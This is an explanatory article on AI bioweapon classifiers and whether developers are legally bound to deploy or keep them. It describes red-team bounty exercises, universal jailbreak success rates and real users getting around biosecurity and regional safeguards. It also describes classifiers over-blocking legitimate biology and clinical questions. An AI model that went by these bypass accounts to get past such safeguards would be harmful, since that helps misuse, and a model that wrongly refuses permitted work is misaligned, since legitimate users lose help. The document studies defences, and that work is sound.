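# Bioweapon classifiers and the law: whether AI developers must deploy them, and whether they must keep them

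## What is a bioweapon classifier, and what would a legal duty to run one mean?

A bioweapon classifier is an AI system that screens the inputs and outputs of a larger AI model and can block exchanges that might help someone make a biological weapon. The larger model is typically a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Some classifiers are separate models, while others are small detectors attached to the main model. Classifiers are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that lowers the chance of misuse. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse and limiting who may use it.

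Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has run bioweapon classifiers since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised their legal status in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI published on 26 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026). He gave credit to the other companies that had adopted classifiers, but wrote that not every company had, and that "there is also nothing requiring companies to keep their classifiers".

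That sentence contains two complaints, that some developers never deployed a classifier and that those that did may remove it. A law could fix either problem without fixing the other. Amodei also has an interest in the matter, because his company, Anthropic, already pays for classifiers and would benefit if its competitors had to pay for them too. Much of the public detail on how classifiers work also comes from Anthropic, so the description below is mostly of its system and relies on its own account.

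### One request, from prompt to account review

Suppose a user asks Claude for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A classifier checks the prompt before the user sees any answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage design that Anthropic's researchers built for this purpose. In the first stage, a linear probe screens every exchange. As the main model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. The probe can be set to flag exchanges readily, since its flag only sends the exchange to a second check. That check takes more computation and combines the probe with a separate language model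 that the researchers trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system blocks an exchange only if the second check also flags it.

If the prompt gets through, the main model begins to answer. The next safeguard, which is older than classifiers, is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Developers show the model examples of refusals and reward the answers that people prefer. The model should refuse most requests for a weapon, leaving the classifier nothing to stop. If the model starts to comply, the classifier evaluates the answer a few word-fragments at a time, as the model produces them, and can cut it off partway. It evaluates the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the second judged each answer without seeing the prompt.

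Products differ in what the user sees after a request is flagged. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in biology, answers instead. For other kinds of misuse, such as spam, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a softer response, in which the system adds instructions that steer the model's reply.

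Review continues after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the safeguards the company introduced with Opus 4, describes "offline" classifiers that monitor past conversations. They can be slower and more accurate than the live ones because nobody is waiting for an answer. They cannot stop the conversations they review, but they can show where the live classifier failed and where it blocked legitimate work. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, including series of questions that would each pass on their own. It can lead the company to close accounts. On 10 September 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of such weapons.

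### Why developers added classifiers to refusal training

Users can find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. Amodei's essay presents classifiers as a second line of defence for this reason. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a field. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks were widely available when the company wrote its safety standard, and almost anyone could use them.

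Universal jailbreaks matter so much to Anthropic because it expects that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, on a project that can fail at many points. Such a person would gain little from one leaked fact of the sort found in a textbook, but might gain a lot from reliable advice throughout the project. The classifiers are therefore designed to make sustained help hard to get, and Anthropic concedes that they offer weaker protection where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

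The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability intact. The Forum recommends layering several imperfect safeguards that fail for different reasons. A separately trained classifier fits that description reasonably well, because a prompt that gets past the main model's refusals must still get past the classifier.

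The need for the extra layer in 2025 is less clear, and the evidence here comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own products. Anthropic switched the layer on for Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model was dangerous enough to require it. It wrote at the time that the risk of AI helping individuals to obtain such weapons was "not yet empirically established". In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the company's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In August the company said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning a real increase in the chance of completing a harmful task.

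### Switching a classifier off

The Frontier Model Forum separates safeguards that change a model's internal parameters from those that operate around the model and leave the parameters alone. Refusal training belongs to the former group, and undoing it means further training. A classifier belongs to the latter. Whoever operates the service can stop acting on its flags, and the same model carries on answering. (Models whose parameters are public raise a separate difficulty, since anyone can run them with no classifier at all.)

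Anthropic's products show that safeguards can be changed separately from the model. HLTH (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying architecture as Fable 5 but runs with some safeguards relaxed, for selected biology researchers among others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a less deliberate case, which came to light in August through an Anthropic risk report. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the company's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. Anthropic's later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but the setting had removed a safeguard that the company regarded as central from a whole channel, without anyone retraining a model.

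Some users are meant to have access without the full classifier, because the same biological work often serves both medicine and weapons. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. As of August 2026, Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and the company admitted that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Trusted access addresses this problem by giving vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed. In its 2025 documents, Anthropic says it manually checks whether an organisation is legitimate, how well it protects information and whether it has followed the usage rules. It continues to monitor exempt users and reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on. Newer versions of the scheme are more formal. Anthropic's *Claude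 Mythos 5.2* mentions a verification programme through which life scientists can apply, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access programme that the company developed with the US government. Any law requiring classifiers would have to specify whether exempting these users violates it.

### Five legal positions

People who ask whether the law "requires safeguards" may mean any of five situations, and developers have much more freedom in some than in others.

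A developer may have no legal duty to run a classifier, and may run one only because it wants to or has told the public that it will. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page last updated in July 2026, describes the company's safety practices under the heading of voluntary commitments.

A duty to disclose obliges the developer to tell the public or a regulator what safeguards it has. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that it runs no bioweapon classifier. Amodei favours starting with disclosure rules and moving to more targeted law once the risks are clearer, although he thinks the time for targeted law on bioweapons may be close. The draft federal bill that his company later shared with members of Congress also leans towards disclosure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists duties to test models, publish safety plans and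 report on new models, along with regular review by outside evaluators. Under the bill, a federal judge could halt a model only if a catastrophe were foreseeable and near-term.

The law could also require a company to follow its own published policy, in which case the company's obligations depend on what it promised. Anthropic's 2025 standard called for measures "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model, and the company acknowledged that those words had several reasonable readings. It chose a largely qualitative one, under which the measures must put significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and rejected stricter ones. A company can also rewrite its policy. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has revised its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce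 human expertise. By Anthropic's own account, its models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new test. There may be good reasons for the change, but a court enforcing the policy would have to enforce the new version.

A duty to reduce risk goes further, because the developer must do so whatever its own policy says, though it can still choose how. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks, but gives them considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document those risks. The Frontier Model Forum's list suggests that a developer might have many means to point to. The developer could, for instance, filter dangerous material out of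 the training data or restrict the model to verified users, and argue that a classifier would add nothing.

A company would be specifically required to have a classifier only if the law named that safeguard. For comparison, a law requiring gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, to screen each order for dangerous sequences would specify the check, while a general duty to prevent misuse would not. Amodei supports mandatory screening of this kind and wrote in January that no federal requirement existed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists an article in *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

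### Deploying and keeping

A duty to deploy requires the developer to have a safeguard in place when it releases a model, while a duty to keep forbids the developer from removing or weakening that safeguard afterwards.

If a company releases a model in March with a working classifier and switches the classifier off in September to save money, it violates a duty to keep the classifier. It would not violate a duty to deploy one if that duty applied only on the day of release. A company that releases a model with no classifier violates a duty to deploy on the first day, but it cannot violate a duty to keep because it has nothing to remove. A law with only a duty to keep would therefore give companies a reason never to install a classifier.

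The same two decisions come out differently under each of the five positions.

| Legal position | Release with no classifier | Switch the classifier off later |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Lawful | Lawful |
| Disclose safeguards | Lawful if the disclosure is accurate | Lawful, perhaps with an updated disclosure |
| Follow one's own policy | Unlawful only if the policy promises a classifier | Lawful if the policy allows it or the developer validly amends it first |
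| Reduce risk by chosen means | Lawful if other measures reduce the risk enough | Lawful if the remaining measures still do |
| Run a named safeguard | Unlawful | Unlawful only if the duty continues after release |

A duty to keep a classifier is harder to define than a duty to deploy one, because classifiers change often and many of the changes are improvements. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On 7 August 2026 it announced a narrower classifier that, in its own testing, cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. The company rewrote the rules defining what the classifier blocks, had experts comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples. This weakened the classifier drastically if "weaken" means blocking fewer requests, but may not have weakened it at all if the word means catching fewer dangerous ones, and one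 would need test results to know. A rule against removing classifiers could also prohibit improvements. Cunningham and colleagues replaced a pair of classifiers with a single one that was harder to evade, and a badly drafted statute might have forbidden the swap.

A developer may also have a good reason to stop running a classifier. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers in 2025, it said it might turn the new measures off if it found that a model was below the danger threshold, which seems sensible for a precaution. A legal duty to keep classifiers running would need an exception for that case, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when it applies.

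The contractor platforms don't fit neatly under either the duty to deploy classifiers or the duty to keep them. Anthropic had classifiers on its public service throughout those eleven months, and it removed nothing from the contractors' channel, because the blocking had never worked there. A lawyer would probably call that a failure to deploy. But if the duty to deploy covers only models released to the public, it might not apply to a channel for hired testers.

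## How well do classifiers work, and what do they cost?

In Anthropic's tests, classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past Claude's refusal training. The extra computing they require has fallen from about a quarter of what it takes to run a model to roughly 1% for one large model. A system Anthropic tried in December 2025 refused about one request in 2,000. Anthropic built the classifiers, designed the tests and sells the models, which is reason for some caution about the results. The 95% figure also comes from an older system than the 1% and one-in-2,000 figures.

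### The 2025 classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early prototype by paying people to break it. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs security competitions, and about 183 actively took part. Each participant received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got Claude to answer them all. An automated grader counted an answer if it scored at least half as well for detail as one from a version of Claude without safety training. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work (range 3,242 to 7,417), nobody had obtained all ten answers with one technique. In nine of the 113 submitted reports, participants got answers to more than six questions.

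The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. A classifier that blocks nearly half of all traffic will naturally block many attacks, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate. Such a classifier could satisfy a statute that required robustness but set no limit on wrongful refusals.

The researchers then built a more practical version. Against a set of synthetic jailbreaks, Claude with refusal training alone gave harmful answers 86% of the time, and the classifiers cut that to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. They also increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7%. These figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological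 and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is probably a better guide to how often a bioweapon classifier would have wrongly refused users at the time.

The share of attacks that succeed depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. With refusal training alone, 86% of the synthetic jailbreaks succeeded. A high figure was likely because the researchers had kept only jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training. When they replayed a sample of attempts from the bounty programme, about 14% succeeded with refusal training alone and 0.5% succeeded once classifiers were added. In both tests, the classifiers cut the number of successful attacks by roughly 95%. Neither 86% nor 14% is an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

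In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past a version of its classifiers for chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers because they learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could learn this only by trying it in a laboratory. They also benefited because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

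Partial protection may still help a lot, because a weapons project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show this. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The researchers call the model illustrative, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that the steps are independent. That assumption fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works at every step.

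### The 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems while developing the two-stage design that Anthropic announced in January 2026. This time, paid testers tried to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
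|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities and used by far the least compute. The probe helped with both, because it takes little compute to run and tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so a combined score catches attacks that one of them alone would miss.

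The evidence that the last system is more robust than the previous generation is thinner than the table suggests, because it rests on a single vulnerability. Had the new system been no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. (This treats the attempts as independent, which they were not quite, and the researchers changed the questions and the prizes partway through the series.)

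No participant in the bounty programme found a technique that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, though this took substantial effort. The failure to find one for the final system is therefore reassuring only about attackers no more skilled than those who tried. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which is within reach of a patient, skilled attacker.

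A successful attack can also make the model less capable. When the researchers applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that someone could devise an attack that lowers performance less.

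Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 chemical-weapons classifier, which the company had tuned differently and measured on another sample. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was closer to a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The final system's refusal rate is still very low. Out of every 10,000 exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 550 to the second check, and the system flagged five.

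### Why the cost figures differ

Anthropic and its staff have given four figures for the computing cost of classifiers: 23.7%, 3.5%, roughly 1% and close to 5%. These are percentages of different quantities.

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 3.5% figure is relative to the cost of those older classifiers, so it does not directly give the new classifiers' share of a company's computing bill. Anthropic's announcement estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to computing costs if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic. That fits the other two figures reasonably well, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

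Amodei wrote in the same month that classifiers came close to 5% of total inference costs "in some models" and cut into the company's margins. He did not name the models or explain how the share was measured. One likely reason for the gap is that a separate classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it protects. If screening a batch of conversations costs $1, it adds 1% to the cost of a model that takes $100 to run on that batch, and 5% to the cost of one that takes $20. Another likely reason is that the December trial was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it, so Amodei may have been describing the older, more expensive classifiers then in service.

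The new system uses so little computation because most exchanges never reach the separate classifier. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, which uses Gemma models published by Google, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word fragment, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

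The percentages exclude the cost of building and maintaining a classifier. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty programme and $55,000 in the public demonstration, and it also pays for staff, expert advice and retraining. These costs do not shrink when a developer has fewer customers, so they are a greater burden for a small company than for Anthropic. Both competition and the size of the savings affect whether a developer would be tempted to drop its classifiers.

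### Outside tests and real bypasses

Anthropic's figures cannot show whether its classifiers are stronger or weaker than other developers'. A fair comparison would test every company's classifiers with the same attackers, questions and grading. Government institutes are well placed to run one, and they have had access to at least some of the systems. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking versions of their classifiers, but their paper does not report the results.

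The companies' own numbers are also hard to compare because their systems are designed differently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's system checks whether a conversation is about biology at all, while the first stage of Anthropic's looks for signs of harm. The share of traffic flagged at that stage would therefore mean something different for each company. OpenAI has also held a competition offering outsiders up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators.

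According to the same briefing, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that real users had also got around safeguards related to biosecurity, including the controls that keep out users from certain regions. These users were "working scientists", and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. The disclosure is part of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes five biological case studies. McPhillips adds that a review of 30 days of activity found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning features.

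The classifiers had mixed success in these cases. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a request in May for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to study how the changes affect it. A classifier blocked the request and Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher from using the more capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had provided only limited uplift.

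Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones from only the activity it had detected. The cases also don't show how well its strongest protections work, because none of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that some older models had lighter biology safeguards because the company thought those models couldn't give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research.

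The scientists also differed from the novices whom the classifiers are mainly meant to stop. A trained virologist needs less help and asks for it in the language of ordinary research. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic acknowledged that a classifier cannot both enable the scientific benefit and prevent the harm when they depend on the same knowledge. A better classifier would not solve this problem, because deciding whether to help such a person requires information about who they are and where they work, which the request may not contain.

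### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

A false positive is a legitimate request that a classifier wrongly blocks. Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, nearly everyone the classifier blocks has probably done nothing wrong, because malicious requests are much rarer than legitimate ones.

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 (one in 100,000) are malicious requests for help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the legitimate ones would block 950 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. About 98% of the blocked requests would therefore be legitimate.

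If *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false positive rate, then the legitimate share of blocked requests is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. This share depends mostly on how *p* compares with *f*.

| Malicious share of requests | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of blocks |
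|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | about 50,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 950 | about 50,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 | about 50,000 | 99.8% |

Catching more attackers barely changes the share of blocks that are mistaken. In the second row, a classifier that caught every malicious request would block 1,000 of them instead of 950, but 98% of its blocks would still fall on legitimate users. Malicious requests would have to make up about one in 1,900 of all requests before they accounted for half the blocks.

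The true share of malicious queries is unknown. It can't be calculated from the 35 research efforts that Anthropic found in a month, because one effort can involve thousands of messages and the company could not tell which efforts, if any, were malicious. But finding 35 on a service with a very large number of users suggests that suspicious projects are rare. The example also explains a small discrepancy in Anthropic's publications. The company's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues give it as the rate for all queries. The two rates are almost the same when nearly all the refused queries are harmless.

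A single block is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it, and a law requiring companies to report every blocked user to the police would lead them to report many students and doctors. Repeated blocks are only somewhat better evidence, because a virologist who triggers the classifier by asking about her work will probably trigger it again the next day for the same innocent reason.

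### The cost to biologists

An average false positive rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for biology questions, because most people never ask Claude about pathogens. If biology made up 1% of requests and all the false positives fell within it, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifier blocked 5% of legitimate biology questions. Those proportions are hypothetical, but Anthropic's researchers found a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues report that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

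The clearest evidence about biology comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a very broad classifier. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes a flood of false positives, which affected people well outside research. Anthropic expected the August 2026 update to cause far fewer interruptions for users who wanted to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and it said that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. All of these people had presumably been triggering the classifier before the update.

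Anthropic argued that holding the model back until the classifier was more precise would have been worse for most users, because it would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology. It therefore chose a wide safety margin, which means the classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless, and narrowed the margin later. We can't tell from the 85% reduction how many legitimate questions the classifier still diverts without knowing how many requests it diverted before the update.

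Professional researchers gained the least, because the company still deliberately blocks much of their work. Its announcement mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked questions about toxins would hinder similar projects, even though it might be working as intended. A count of false positives may omit these refusals, because the developer has chosen to block ordinary users from the topic.

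Legitimate users lost access to the best model for some tasks, but the evidence does not show how many research projects were delayed or abandoned. Answers from Opus 5 and trusted access both reduce the loss, although people without an institution to vouch for them may find trusted access hard to get. How much the loss should count against a mandate depends on how much danger the classifiers avert.

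### Openly published classifiers

A small developer can start with a classifier that another organisation has published for anyone to download, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, PolyGuard or Qwen3Guard. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the vendor Astroware AI, presents two more, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The company trained them by a method modelled on Anthropic's. It wrote rules for what to block and what to allow, and used them to generate training examples. It also paired each category of harmful request with harmless requests on the same topic, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise intent and not just alarming words.

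Such a small classifier takes little computation to run. Computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 0.8-billion-parameter version would add about 3% to the computation a 27-billion-parameter model uses to read a prompt. Because the classifier checks only the prompt, it would add no computation while the model writes its answer, but it also cannot stop a dangerous answer partway through.

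In Astroware's own tests, the smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven public benchmarks. The larger model wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. These false-positive rates can't fairly be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, because many harmless prompts in safety benchmarks resemble harmful ones, while most real requests don't. If the 4.3% rate did hold in ordinary use, the classifier would block 430 of every 10,000 harmless requests. The benchmarks also cover general safety, including toxic language, so good scores on them are little evidence that a classifier can tell a dangerous virology question from a routine one.

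To build a good bioweapon classifier, a developer needs specialised training data, and the published work helps only in part. Cunningham and colleagues give the formulas they used to train their probe, and another company could follow them. But a probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so each developer has to train its own on examples of dangerous and harmless biology. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their method for security reasons, and Anthropic has not released its classifiers for others to run. A small developer could therefore install a general classifier cheaply, but to turn it into a good bioweapon classifier, it would still need biologists who can judge which requests are dangerous and testers who can check whether people can get around it.

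## Which developers run classifiers, and would they keep them without a law?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run biological classifiers, and either company can change its rules about them without outside approval. Anthropic has promised to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. OpenAI has promised safeguards that match the risk, but has not committed to a blocking classifier. So far, the companies have made changes mostly to address complaints about over-blocking or to give vetted scientists more access. Amodei's worry that companies will drop classifiers to save money is reasonable in theory, but whether they would do so depends heavily on how much a classifier costs and what rivals do.

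Amodei did not name the other companies that had adopted classifiers or the ones that had not. The comparison here covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers may also run classifiers, but this comparison does not show whether they do.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and version 3.4, described here, took effect in July. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of other companies and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide measures alone.

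Anthropic's own plan covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company says it will "maintain or improve" protections that include classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, along with exemptions for trusted users. It says the details may change but the measures will stay equally or more robust over time. Anthropic is therefore promising to keep a safeguard as well as deploy one, regardless of what rivals do.

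But the only concrete benchmark in Anthropic's promise is its first system, so the company could replace its 2026 classifiers with ones about as good as those from 2025 and still meet that part of the promise. The wording about staying equally robust suggests that the standard rises as the classifiers improve, but Anthropic does not name a test for whether a new system is as robust as the old one.

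A footnote describes the company's plan as an overview of commitments that Anthropic makes elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. One of those documents, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains what Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Another is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards in line with what a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. If Anthropic switched off its biological classifier, these rules would require it to give a public explanation, but it is less clear whether it would have broken them.

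Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is less specific. It recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using their products or stealing their models. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's behaviour, quick detection of misuse, or both, with evidence that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat them. A developer could meet this standard without a classifier if it found another way. So although Amodei complains that nothing requires companies to keep classifiers, Anthropic does not recommend in its policy that every developer run one. It recommends that third parties, perhaps through national regulation, decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

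Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter. The 2025 version described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

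The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any changes to it. The board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help to choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. As a reason for wanting this freedom, Amodei writes that even with its own voluntary rules, Anthropic has repeatedly drawn lines that seemed important beforehand and silly afterwards.

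### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's published rules contain little about its biological classifier. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework sorts models into three tiers of chemical and biological danger. A Tier 2 model gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human help.

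OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate" safeguards and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. It mentions classifiers once, in a list of post-launch monitoring tools that help it decide whether it needs further measures. It does not commit to running a classifier that blocks answers. In terms of the five legal positions described earlier, OpenAI has promised to reduce risk by means it chooses, while Anthropic has named a specific safeguard.

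When OpenAI (2026) announced its newer document, it said that its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, was still the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law requires. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capability, the level below Critical. It can argue that malicious users will be unable to get the model to help them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A blocking classifier helps support the first argument, but OpenAI warns against treating its examples of safeguards as a checklist.

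OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to requiring the company to keep its classifiers. OpenAI must reassess an existing model if a significant change in its deployment conditions means the earlier report on its safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Switching off a classifier that the report relied on would presumably count as such a change. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would then judge whether the remaining safeguards were good enough and make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders would decide.

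Senior staff can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the company's lawyers manage the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight. OpenAI must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days after the update, so it could act on a weaker rule for up to a month before telling the public.

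### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The Preparedness Framework covers the situation that worries Amodei, in which another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own required safeguards. It must first judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

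These conditions are easiest to meet in the worst case, when a capable model is available with no protection. An attacker then has little reason to struggle with OpenAI's classifier, so removing it might add little to the overall risk. Almost any safeguard is also more protective than none. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since they cannot each be more protective than the other. But other developers may still lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful frontier developer.

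Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause may not last. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra model prompted the rewrite and has no direct bearing on the clause, but the rewrite gives the company an opportunity to drop it.

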